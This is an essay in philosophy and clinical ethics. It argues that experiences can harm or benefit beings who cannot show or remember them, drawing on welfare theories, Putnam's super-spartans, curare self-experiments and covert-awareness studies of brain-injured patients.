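# Welfare and moral status in beings that cannot remember or communicate

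## The thesis and the terms it uses

Welfare is how well or badly a being's life or present state is going for that being. People usually learn about each other's welfare from what they show or say, and about their own past welfare from memory, but both sources can fail. A newborn cannot describe a pain and will not remember it. A patient under a paralysing drug cannot wince, and a person with advanced dementia may forget a bad morning by lunchtime. The thesis is that an experience can benefit or harm a being even if the being cannot show what it feels and will not remember it. Philosophers debate this as a question about what makes a life go badly, and anaesthetists and neurologists face it when they decide how much pain relief to give a patient who will never report pain.

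Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a dislocated shoulder. The doctor gives her a sedative that leaves her able to answer questions, then pulls the bone back into its socket. While he pulls, she rates the pain eight out of ten, but he is holding her arm and she is too drowsy to get away. An hour later she remembers nothing after the injection, and she thanks the staff for a painless procedure. Did the pain harm her?

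The woman is fictional, but people under sedation do report pain. In Kang, Nakae and colleagues' *Effects of sedation on subjective perception of pain intensity* (2017), deeply sedated volunteers still rated the pain of electric shocks at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.2 when awake. One answer to the question is that she was in pain, she said so, and pain is bad for people. Another is that nobody, including the woman, now has any complaint. To get past this disagreement, we need to define some terms.

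### Welfare and the three standard theories of it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the word "for" to distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but it is not good *for* the painting. To harm a being is to lower its welfare, and to benefit it is to raise its welfare. A single event can do both. The doctor's pull hurt the woman but mended her shoulder, and on balance she was better off. These definitions leave open whether the pain itself was bad for her.

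One can also assess welfare either at a moment or over a whole life. Bramble has argued that only the whole-life assessment makes sense, and Bradley has replied to him. An hour of forgotten pain seems large during that hour but very small over a whole life, so some of the disagreement about the woman may come from people assessing her welfare over different periods.

Philosophers also disagree about what welfare consists in, and the standard answers fall into three families.

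Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured a pain by its intensity and duration, neither of which depends on whether anyone notices or remembers the pain. Memory and expression can still matter to a hedonist because they can lead to further pleasure or pain. For example, remembering a pain can hurt, and a cry can bring relief.

On desire theories, a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Memory matters because it contributes to the desires people have about their past and the shape of their lives, and expression matters because people want others to hear them. Versions of the theory have different implications for the shoulder case. If current desires count, the continued pain was bad for the woman because she wanted it to stop. If priority goes to her desires about her life as a whole, an hour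 she never hears about might barely affect her welfare.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this theory, memory and expression may be directly part of the good life, because it is hard to know one's own life without remembering it or to keep a friendship without communicating. Losing either would then be a harm in its own right. A forgotten pain could still be harmful, provided the list includes pleasure and pain, and by the encyclopedia's test, a list should include everything that makes people better off.

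The thesis does not require settling which theory of welfare is correct. Hedonism, the simpler desire theories and any sensible objective-list theory all imply that an hour of unwanted pain is in some way bad for whoever feels it, though they differ on why.

### Moral patients, sentience and consciousness

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. Moral status is the standing that a moral patient has, which some philosophers hold to be equal for all patients and others hold to come in degrees. Nowak (2023), in *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Warren. You go on holiday and leave your house with a friend. If he sells your kitchen appliances, he wrongs you and does nothing to the stove. If he sells your pet pig to a meat packer, it is less clear that you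 are the only victim. If he sells your baby to a black-market broker, he has wronged the baby as well. The baby cannot protest and will not remember the sale, and hardly anyone would think that this gets the friend off. (The example is not a clean test, because the sale also changes the rest of the child's life.)

Some moral theories rely more than others on the idea of "wronging" a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that utilitarians can say a being has moral status if its interests must be counted when working out which action is best. They may add that leaving those interests out wrongs the being, but their theory doesn't require this claim.

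The thesis is about welfare, which is different from moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) explicitly connects the two. It states that if others can make a being better or worse off, that being is a moral patient, and there is a responsibility at least not to harm it needlessly. The paper leaves open whether a being could be a moral patient for other reasons.

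The usual reason to think a being has welfare is that it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Bentham was asking about sentience when he asked whether animals can suffer. In *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury*, Weijer, Peterson and colleagues (2014) base their ethics for unresponsive patients on sentience. They argue that a patient who can feel pain or pleasure has interests, and that the weight of those interests does not depend on the ability to reason. Their example is that letting a young child suffer needlessly is just as wrong as letting an adult suffer needlessly.

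Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, which is having any experience at all. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A creature that saw colours and heard tones but minded none of it would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness in the 1990s, though in ordinary life the two occur together, as when the woman with the shoulder pain both felt it and could rate it with a number.

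The distinction between access and feeling matters because a report is direct evidence of access, while pain seems to be bad because of how it feels. Whether there can be feeling without any access is still disputed. The thesis does not depend on the answer, since a paralysed person can think "this hurts" clearly and be unable to say it.

### What can go missing

"She won't remember it" can refer to the loss of several kinds of memory. Working memory holds something in mind for a few seconds after it has gone. Tseng, Kong and colleagues (2017) studied working memory for pain in *Determining the Neural Substrate for Encoding a Memory of Human Pain* by having volunteers compare stimuli across a delay. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one has experienced. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as knowing that dislocated shoulders hurt. Implicit memory is a lasting effect of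 past experience on feeling or behaviour without conscious recall. For example, a patient might tense up at the smell of a clinic without knowing why.

A person can lose one of these and keep the others. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new lasting memories after an injury, illness or drug, and the sedative midazolam causes a temporary form of it. *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* reports that the drug impairs explicit memory, the kind a person can consciously recall, far more than implicit memory. If the woman in the example had midazolam, she lost her memory of the episode. She still had enough working memory to answer the doctor, and she may also have kept an implicit trace of the episode, so her inability to recall it doesn't show that it left no mark.

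Expression is any outward sign of an inner state, from reflex and facial movement to speech, and it too can fail in several ways. Some people cannot move. In locked-in syndrome, as Weijer and colleagues describe it, a patient with an intact mind cannot move limbs or mouth and may have only vertical eye movements to communicate with. Infants move and cry freely but have no language. Other beings give signs that the people around them miss. The extreme case is covert awareness, in which a patient's behaviour shows no awareness, but it can be inferred from brain activity that follows instructions and is detectable only with a scanner or electrodes.

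### Three kinds of dependence

Nobody disputes that welfare depends on memory and expression somehow. The argument is over how, and the word "depends" hides at least three relations.

*Constitutive dependence* means that memory or expression is part of what a harm is. For example, if being harmed by an operation consisted of having a bad memory of it afterward, the woman's pain would never have been a harm, because she forgot it.

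*Causal dependence* means that memory or expression changes the size of a harm. A patient who remembers an agonising procedure may dread the next one for weeks, and that dread is further suffering. A patient who can shout gets a larger dose of painkiller and suffers for less time.

*Evidential dependence* means that others rely on memory or expression to find out about an experience. For example, the classic way to learn whether a patient was conscious during an operation is to ask her afterwards. *General Anesthesia* points out that this misses experiences that occurred but left no explicit memory.

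These are easy to confuse, and pain researchers spent years separating them in one case. *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* quotes a 1999 statement that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". This is sound advice to clinicians about evidence, since it tells them to believe their patients, but as a literal account of what pain is, it would mean that those who cannot speak have none. The definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) adopted in 1979 drew a similar objection, because it covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* reports Anand and Craig's complaint that such wording relied on self-report and risked excluding infants, people with degenerative brain disease and all other animals. The philosopher Aydede, in *Does the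 IASP definition of pain need updating?*, thought that the critics had misread the definition.

The association revised the text in 2020 anyway. The new version, given by Andersen (2021) in *This is not the end*, no longer mentions description and defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or threatened tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* quotes a note attached to the definition, which adds that verbal description is only one of several behaviours that express pain and that an inability to communicate does not rule pain out. The profession has therefore settled on the evidential reading of expression.

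The question of memory is less settled. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026) followed 1,043 adults who received propofol, an anaesthetic that often burns as it enters the vein. Anaesthetists saw some reaction to the injection in 676 of them. The next day, only 102 people remembered any pain, with a median rating of 7 out of 10. Of those who had reacted, 607 recalled no pain. The researchers suggest that recall may be the outcome that matters more to patients, and ask whether anaesthetists need to prevent the pain in everyone or should concentrate on those likely to remember it.

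One might discount the 607 for two different reasons. The first is that they may have felt nothing and pulled the hand back by reflex, a possibility Bellouni and colleagues raise. A supporter of the thesis can accept this reason, because it questions whether there was any experience at all. It fits some patients better than others, since 116 of those who remembered nothing had complained aloud, which a spinal reflex cannot explain. The second reason is that they felt the burn but it does not count because it is gone. Bellouni and colleagues do not go that far. Their stated concerns are satisfaction with care and anxiety before later procedures, which are causal matters. But a hospital that stopped treating injection pain purely because patients forget it would need the constitutive claim to justify doing so. Otherwise it would have to argue that a few seconds of burning are too minor to treat,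 and that argument would apply equally to the patients who remember.

### The thesis and the argument for it

Stated more exactly, the thesis is that neither the ability to show an experience nor later memory of it is a necessary part of that experience's being good or bad for the one who has it. This rules out constitutive dependence but not causal or evidential dependence. The thesis is also compatible with the objective list theorist's idea that memory is one of the good things in life, because memory can be *a* good without being a condition on every other good and harm.

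The basic argument has two premises.

- **Premise 1.** A being that has a bad experience is harmed by it when it occurs.
- **Premise 2.** Having such an experience requires neither the ability to show it nor later memory of it.
- **Conclusion.** A being can be harmed without being able to show it and without remembering it.

A parallel argument about good experiences gives the other half of the thesis, about benefit.

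The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject one of its premises. Premise 1 concerns value, and "harmed" in it means made worse off in that respect, so the mended shoulder is not a counterexample. People who think that welfare belongs only to whole lives have the most reason to resist this premise, but even they might agree that an extra hour of agony makes a life slightly worse. They would drop the phrase "when it occurs" from the premise.

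Premise 2 is a claim about what experiences are. It concerns only later memory, so it could be true even if no one can feel a pain without holding it in working memory for a second or so. It also has to cover cases where expression and memory are both missing. Someone might accept that a pain can go unremembered, as the woman's did, and that a pain can go unshown, as a paralysed patient's does, but still insist that a real pain must be either remembered or shown. The shoulder case doesn't rule out this view, because the woman spoke. To remove both expression and memory, one would have to add a paralysing drug to the sedative, and then nothing she did or said, at the time or later, would settle whether she had felt anything. This raises the dispute over constitutive and evidential dependence again, which is whether the missing evidence is a reason to doubt the pain or only a reason to doubt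 our means of detecting it.

Even if both premises hold, they do not establish which beings are sentient, because the argument starts from a being that has a bad experience and works out what follows. Silence neither indicates hidden suffering nor proves its absence, since a stone also shows nothing and remembers nothing. Nowak holds that a patient who has irreversibly lost the capacity for consciousness cannot be harmed. A defender of the thesis can agree but still needs an independent way to tell which silent patients have lost that capacity.

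## Whether a being must be able to show what it feels

Premise 2 includes the claim that a being can have a bad experience without being able to show it. The disputed case is a being that has no way of expressing pain at all, unlike a person who hides a headache but could have groaned. Two lines of argument cast doubt on the claim. One comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and connects pain with behaviour in general, and the other comes from the philosopher R. G. Frey, who made language a condition of having interests.

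### Behaviour as the criterion of pain

In section 281 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein is claiming that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. He answers that having sensations, seeing, being deaf and being unconscious can be said "only of a living human being and what resembles (behaves like)" one. This is a remark about where such words apply. We don't have to examine a kettle to rule out a headache, because the word doesn't apply to kettles.

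The remark rests on an account of how people learn to talk about pain. A child falls over and cries, and adults teach her to say "it hurts" in place of some of the crying. On this account, crying and flinching are *criteria* of pain because they help to fix what the word means. A fast pulse is only a symptom, since people had to discover that it goes with pain. Once the child has learned the word, her saying it becomes a further criterion, and adults will believe her even when she isn't crying. Behaviour can still mislead, since actors scream without pain and some people bear pain in silence. Wittgenstein denied that the connection between pain and behaviour was one of entailment.

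Wittgenstein also asked what it would be like if human beings showed no outward signs of pain (quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). He answered that nobody could teach a child the word "toothache", and that a child clever enough to invent a name for the sensation couldn't make himself understood. In a better-known comparison, in *Philosophical Investigations, Sec. 293*, he imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word could still have a use even if the boxes all held different things, but it wouldn't be the name of what is in the box.

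If all this is right, people who never showed pain could not have taught each other our word for it, but it doesn't follow that their teeth never hurt. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) warns against confusing the conditions for talking about pain as we do with the conditions for pain to exist. A follower of Wittgenstein will object that it is unclear what we would be claiming to exist if every ordinary ground for using the word were gone. The dispute is over whether a word that people learned from those who cry can describe beings that never do. Putnam tried to show that it can by describing such beings.

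### Super-spartans, X-worlders and weather watchers

Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, which originally held that all talk about minds translates into talk about what people do or would do. By 1961, when he first read the paper aloud, he thought no philosopher still held that. But many thought the meaning of "pain" implied some weaker link to behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally show it. Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, and after they found the virus they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. He argued that they hadn't changed the word's meaning, because "polio" had always stood for whatever normally caused the symptoms. Pain is likewise the usual cause of wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

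Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sweat or grit their teeth. They may admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony, and they dislike it as much as anyone. A behaviourist can point out that their children still howl, and say that a species can feel pain as long as its immature members show it. Putnam replies by supposing that, after millions of years, the children are born already speaking the language and committed to hiding their pain. One adult then abandons this commitment and starts to groan, and he reports that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to say that it is proper to ascribe pain to the whole species only because this one adult existed. Putnam thought this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

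The X-worlders have gone further and suppressed even talk of pain, pretending not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says and does nothing.

Putnam argues that nobody could tell X-worlders from people who had never felt pain by behaviour alone, but that other evidence could reveal the difference. Suppose scientists detect waves coming from human brains and learn to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts, and the same code turns the X-worlders' waves into coherent sentences about pain. This would be evidence that they feel pain, because random noise doesn't decode into English. Astronomers similarly infer from lines in the sun's spectrum that it contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check. The inference could also fail. Putnam imagines a second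 set of waves that decode as gloating about fooling the Earthlings, and he agrees that we would then doubt the first set. Since there could be evidence for and against the X-worlders' pain, Putnam can answer the objection that he has simply written an undetectable difference into the story.

The super-spartan example shows that pain doesn't require involuntary signs, and the X-worlder example shows that it doesn't require reports either. But both peoples still want to cry out and have to make an effort not to. A behaviourist can therefore fall back on the view that being in pain is partly a matter of being inclined to show it, even when something prevents this.

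Galen Strawson's weather watchers lack even a disposition to behave. They are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet, with sensations, beliefs, desires and a deep interest in the local weather, but they don't have the physiology for behaviour of any kind. The case fits Strawson's general view in *Mental Reality* that the main candidates for mental phenomena are "in the head" and that behaviour is at most something they cause.

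As Milligan explains in *Whimsical Desires*, the claim that desires need dispositions becomes trivially true if we can add any ability we like to the conditions that trigger a disposition. Everyone who has a desire would then automatically have a matching disposition, because they would bring about what they want if they were able to. This is why it doesn't help to object that a weather watcher hoping for sunshine *would* cheer if it had a body that could.

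Strawson's weather watchers are less convincing than Putnam's super-spartans. Super-spartans are people like us with a strange code of honour, and Putnam's decoding works because scientists can first check it on humans who talk. With a species that has never behaved in any way, scientists would have nothing to check it against. A follower of Wittgenstein could fairly object that Strawson says these creatures have feelings but doesn't explain what makes that true.

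This leaves room for a weaker behavioural view, on which a species that feels pain must normally show it, even if some members never do. Putnam's example of fully acculturated children counts against this view as a claim about the meaning of "pain", but the view is still a sensible guide to where to look for pain. It is also compatible with the thesis in the human cases. A patient under a paralysing drug belongs to a species that cries out when hurt, and she has probably done so herself. In Wittgenstein's own remark, a living human being is the standard case of something that has sensations. The weaker view challenges the thesis only for kinds of being that have no natural expression of pain, and the argument for the thesis is not meant to show that those beings are sentient.

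### A paralysed volunteer

Curare poisoning is a real example of how a person could feel without being able to show it. Curare is a South American hunting poison that blocks the signal from nerve to muscle. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to keep animals still, and they argued about whether the animals could feel anything. According to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, the French physiologist Claude Bernard found that frog limbs shielded from the drug still reacted to a pinprick. He also cited people who had survived curare poisoning and said they had been conscious throughout. By contrast, *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904) quotes a professor who held that small doses leave sensation intact but laboratory doses abolish it, and he too cited survivors. An article called *Curare* (1916) observed that only statements from people who had recovered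 from the drug could settle the question, and that such people were rare.

The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* describes how, by the 1940s, some anaesthetists who believed that curare sedated people were operating on patients with no other anaesthetic or only a local one. UCSF reports that children old enough to talk complained afterwards that they had felt everything. The anaesthetist Scott Smith volunteered to take the drug himself.

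At 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946, Smith's colleagues began giving him 200 units of d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of curare, infused over fifteen minutes. They recorded his brain waves to confirm that he was awake. He had agreed to speak for as long as he could and then to signal with whatever muscles he could still move. By 2:20 he couldn't speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. Asked whether he needed a breathing tube, he signalled no. They gave him more of the drug. At 2:26 he was still answering questions correctly and could feel pain when they tested it, though he could no longer breathe unaided or open his eyes. When his colleagues lifted his eyelids, he saw double because his eyes wouldn't move. Over the next twenty minutes he lost the rest of his voluntary movement. They put in the breathing tube at 2:45 and began to reverse the drug at 2:51, and by six o'clock he felt weak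 but otherwise normal. Smith and his colleagues published the timed record in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

In an interview thirty years later, Smith said that he had felt as if he were drowning and would have given "anything to be able to take one deep breath". The few seconds it took to insert the tube had seemed very long to him. Memories can grow more dramatic over three decades, so the interview is better evidence that he was awake than of how much he suffered.

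One person who goes on feeling under curare is enough to refute the claim that the drug takes away feeling along with movement, though a single volunteer can't show how often patients suffer under it or how badly. The claim could survive only if Smith lost consciousness at some point and later invented the rest. But he was still signalling correctly and feeling pain after he could no longer speak or breathe. Curare acts where nerve meets muscle, and nothing about that suggests that feeling would stop when the last muscle did.

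Smith's result also held up when others repeated it. The Bounds of Cognition (2010) quotes a 1993 paper by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett on volunteers under complete neuromuscular block. A tourniquet can keep the blocking drug out of one forearm, leaving that hand free to signal. The volunteers answered questions promptly and corrected the experimenter when he misunderstood them. Afterwards they accurately recalled particular events in the room, which would be hard if they had invented the memories.

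A less careful experiment shows why the conditions mattered. *Curare* (Nature's Poisons, 2014) describes how Frederick Prescott took 30 mg of d-tubocurarine in 1946 and was completely paralysed within two minutes. He was terrified, but nobody in the room noticed. He lost consciousness just as his colleagues started artificial respiration, so a sceptic could dispute what his case showed about the drug.

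Smith was much like an X-worlder, except that a drug had silenced him, and only temporarily. His case refutes the view that a person must be able to show a pain at the time she feels it. It doesn't refute the dispositional view, because he would have struggled if his muscles had worked, and he described the experience later. He also remembered it, so someone who thinks a real pain must be either shown or remembered can accept everything he reported.

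### Frey's argument that interests need language

Unlike Smith, who had words for his distress but could not utter them, infants have no words. In *Interests and Rights* (1980), Frey argued in three steps that a creature without language has no interests.

- **Interests need desires.** Oil is good for a tractor, but the tractor has no stake in getting any. To have interests in the sense that matters morally, a being has to want things.
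- **Desires need beliefs.** A book collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Without some such belief he would have no such desire.
- **Beliefs need language.** To believe something, according to Frey, is to hold a sentence true. A cat that believed the door was locked would have to hold true the sentence "The door is locked", and in the passage quoted in MDWiki's *Raymond Frey* he saw no reason to credit cats or human infants with sentences.

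It follows that infants have no interests. If harming a being means setting back its interests, then nothing can harm an infant.

In an extract in Animal Ethics' *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey wrote that animals can suffer and must therefore be conscious. He thought that they lack only the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences as their own. So he accepted premise 2's claim about expression, at least as it applies to speech. But his argument challenges premise 1, that a bad experience harms whoever has it.

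The third step is the easiest to attack. MDWiki gives two replies. One is that a cat can believe something without having the concept of belief, just as it can digest food without having the concept of digestion. The other is that humans could not have developed language without already having some beliefs. Frey's account may also lead to an infinite regress, because holding a sentence true seems to be a belief about that sentence, which would require holding a further sentence true.

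The second step fits the collector better than it fits a creature in pain. He has to believe that a book is missing from his collection before he can want it, but it is much less clear what a newborn has to believe in order to want a burning sensation to stop. If that urge is too crude to count as a desire, the first step becomes doubtful, because a being could then suffer badly and have no interest in the suffering ending. Frey can't easily avoid this problem, since he admits that animals suffer. A hedonist would reject the first step outright. The argument has more force against a desire theorist, whose best response is to allow desires that don't need sentences.

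### Feinberg on interests and representatives

Like Frey after him, Feinberg (1974) based interests on desires and beliefs, but in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* he reached a very different conclusion about silent beings. His *interest principle* is that the beings that can have rights are precisely those that have or can have interests. He gave two reasons. A holder of rights must be something that others can represent, and nobody can represent something without interests. It must also be capable of benefiting in its own person. Custodians can keep the Taj Mahal in good repair for the sake of a nation's pride or for art lovers, but not for the building's own sake, because it has no welfare.

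Feinberg agreed with Frey that a desire presupposes something like a belief, but he set the standard low enough for a "brute expectation" to count, so on his view many of the higher animals have interests. Newborns are a harder case for him because he allowed that they might lack even the capacity for such expectations in their first few hours. He based most of their rights on the interests they will soon have, but added that a newborn's capacity to feel pain may be enough by itself to give it an interest and a right. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory unless feeling pain already involves wanting it to stop. The exception is still sensible, because an infant's interest in not being hurt now shouldn't depend on what it will want later.

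Some writers had denied rights to animals because animals cannot claim them. Feinberg pointed out that babies can't claim anything either, and courts enforce their rights through proxies. An agent who only passes on instructions is no use to a being that gives none, but trustees and lawyers use their own judgment on a client's behalf, and the client can be entirely passive. Clients can usually hire and dismiss their agents and waive their rights, which no infant or dog could do. Feinberg replied that representation doesn't require these powers, since a court can appoint a lawyer for a defendant who is absent or doesn't want one. A being can therefore have a claim on others without being able to make it. But its representative still has to find out how it is faring.

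Feinberg concluded that a patient no longer has a good of her own if irreversible brain damage has left her permanently without awareness. The people who manage her care are then custodians, like the keepers of the Taj Mahal. He didn't think it followed that anyone should let her die, and he allowed that her earlier expressed wishes might still bind others. In his view she has no good of her own because she lacks awareness and desire, and her silence matters only as a sign of that lack. The sign is fallible, because researchers have since found covert awareness in some patients whose behaviour would have led him to class them as unaware.

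## Patients who are aware but cannot respond

When Feinberg compared permanently unaware patients to the Taj Mahal in 1974, doctors could look for awareness only in a patient's behavior. Researchers can now ask a patient to imagine something and look for the effect in her brain activity. Some patients have followed such instructions after years in which nobody thought they were aware. But these tests miss most of the patients who can follow instructions at the bedside, so a patient who fails one may still be aware.

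### The conditions doctors have to tell apart

A person with a severe brain injury may first be in a coma, neither awake nor aware. Some patients then enter a vegetative state, in which they open their eyes, yawn and go through cycles of sleep and waking, but still show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, notes that many doctors now prefer the term "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" because it is less pejorative. The newer name also describes only what doctors observe and leaves open what the patient experiences.

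Patients in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go. Shepherd (2016), in *Moral Conflict in the Minimally Conscious State*, lists following something with the eyes, obeying a command and speaking intelligibly. Doctors have had this diagnosis only since 2002, according to *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state*, so older studies of vegetative patients may include people who would now count as minimally conscious. Doctors also divide minimally conscious patients into "plus" patients, who obey commands, speak intelligibly or do both, and "minus" patients, who do neither but may track a moving object.

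In locked-in syndrome, which is not a disorder of consciousness, a patient's mind is intact but she may be able to move only her eyes. The usual cause is a loss of blood supply to part of the brainstem, according to *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019). A patient who also loses her eye movements can look exactly like someone in a vegetative state.

Doctors can't diagnose covert awareness at the bedside. Researchers usually call it cognitive motor dissociation, a term the neurologist Nicholas Schiff proposed in 2015 for patients who can think but whose behaviour is absent or purposeless. *What names for covert awareness?* points out that this definition doesn't quite fit "minus" patients, because following an object with one's eyes is purposeful. Researchers still include these patients under the term, which affects how to read the largest study.

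### Asking a patient to imagine playing tennis

Adrian Owen and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2006 with one woman whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) describes the test.

1. They put her in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain through changes in blood flow.
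2. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, and then to relax.
3. They asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house for 30 seconds, and then to relax.
4. They repeated the tasks and checked whether activity rose in the areas appropriate to each one and stopped when she was told to relax.
5. They compared her scans with those of healthy volunteers doing the same thing.

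Her brain activity was indistinguishable from theirs. The two tasks involve different brain areas, so a brain that only became more active at the sound of a voice would not produce the right pattern. Hearing the word "tennis" might set off a brief automatic response, but it is harder to see why that response would last the full 30 seconds until someone said "relax".

Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009) were not persuaded. In *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, they pointed out that the brains of unconscious patients under anaesthesia also process language, sometimes in complex ways. They thought the scans were compatible with no consciousness, with intermittent and incomplete consciousness, or with full awareness like that of locked-in patients.

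Later work made the first of these less plausible, at least for some patients. Martin Monti and colleagues found in 2010 that 4 of 23 patients diagnosed as vegetative could produce the right brain activity on command. Researchers also used the task to ask patients questions, with tennis imagined for one answer and the house for the other. One man, whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years, correctly answered twelve questions over several sessions, including what his name was and where he was. Nothing in a question about his name would trigger the brain activity for tennis rather than the house, so he had to understand the question, know the answer and remember which image stood for it.

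Scanners are expensive and some patients can't go into one, so researchers also use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In an example from *International Study Detects Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the patient hears "imagine opening and closing your hand" and, 15 to 30 seconds later, an instruction to stop. Analysts then look for a consistent difference between the EEG recorded after the first instruction and the EEG recorded after the second. Some compare the strength of the signal at each electrode, correcting for the few electrodes that will differ by chance. Others train a machine-learning algorithm to tell the two periods apart. If the difference is reliable, they conclude that the patient was following the instruction.

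### How often unresponsive patients follow commands

The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data from 353 adults tested at six centres in the United States, Britain and continental Europe between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, and within a week of it an fMRI test, an EEG test or both. The bedside examiners didn't know the results of the brain tests.

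| Bedside result | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious "minus" | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| All without a visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Among patients whom the bedside examination had classed as unconscious, one in five responded covertly. The 25% figure also includes patients in the "minus" group, who made up 32 of the 60 covert responders. These patients had already shown some awareness at the bedside, for instance by following an object with their eyes, so the tests revealed only that they could also follow commands. The common summary that "one in four unresponsive patients is conscious" therefore slightly overstates the result, as does Hawkins's application of the figure to the vegetative state.

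We can't use the study to estimate how common covert command following is in general, because many families had heard about the research and volunteered a relative, and the patients with long-standing injuries had all survived long enough to take part. The share of patients with covert responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The cause of the injury also seemed to matter. Among patients without a visible response, 39 of 108 with traumatic injuries followed commands on a brain test, compared with only 4 of 45 whose brains had been starved of oxygen, for example by a cardiac arrest.

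The fMRI and EEG results hardly agreed with each other. Bodien and colleagues found a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 means that two tests agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. The researchers suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate between sessions, or that the two tests measure different abilities. Two tests that often fail to detect awareness would disagree fairly often even if every positive result was correct. But agreement this close to chance makes false positives harder to dismiss, despite the care that the centres took to avoid them.

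### What a negative result shows

Hawkins describes an earlier fMRI study in which three patients failed to show that they were following commands. One later recovered enough to speak and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

Her case isn't surprising given the last row of the table. All 112 patients in that row had obeyed a command or spoken intelligibly in front of an examiner, but the brain tests missed 69 of them. In the centres' own trials, each with between 5 and 16 healthy volunteers, the tests detected 70% to 100% of them. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining an action again and again for several minutes takes more concentration and memory than squeezing a hand once.

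Bayes's theorem shows how much a negative result should change our minds. Imagine 1,000 patients with no visible response to commands, and suppose that 300 of them can follow commands covertly. This prior of 30% is purely illustrative. Suppose also that the tests detect these patients at the same rate as they detected the visible responders, 38%, and that there are no false positives. The tests will then pick out about 115 of the 300 and miss 185. The 700 patients who can't follow commands will all test negative too, making 885 negative results. So a patient who tests negative still has a 185 in 885 chance of being able to follow commands, or 21%. In general, if *p* is the prior and *s* is the detection rate,

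probability after a negative test = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

A doctor who initially put the probability of awareness at 60% would lower it to 48% after a negative result. Using both fMRI and EEG makes a negative result more informative. Together they detected 25 of the 43 visible responders who had both tests (58%). At that detection rate, negative results on both would lower the probability from 30% to 15%.

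The weakest assumption here is that the tests detect covert and visible responders equally well. If they did, and only 30% of unresponsive patients could follow commands, about 12% of unresponsive patients would test positive. In the study, 25% did. One explanation is that the true share is much higher than 30%. With a detection rate of 38%, it would have to be around 65%. Another is that some of the positives were false. A third is that covert responders are better at the imagery than visible responders, perhaps because their injuries affected movement more than thought. If 30% could follow commands, a detection rate of 83% would produce the observed 25%, and a patient who tested negative would then have about a 7% chance of being able to follow commands. This detection rate seems too optimistic, since it would mean that severely injured patients do about as well as healthy volunteers. But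 the possibility shows that the 21% estimate is too uncertain to give a family as an exact figure.

All these numbers measure the ability to follow commands, which is different from awareness. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a patient may fail because she is asleep, cannot hear, doesn't understand the instruction or forgets it. None of these would prevent her from feeling the pain of a dislocated shoulder. An infant would also fail the tennis test. A negative result is therefore not very strong evidence that a patient cannot follow commands, and it is weaker still as evidence that she is not sentient.

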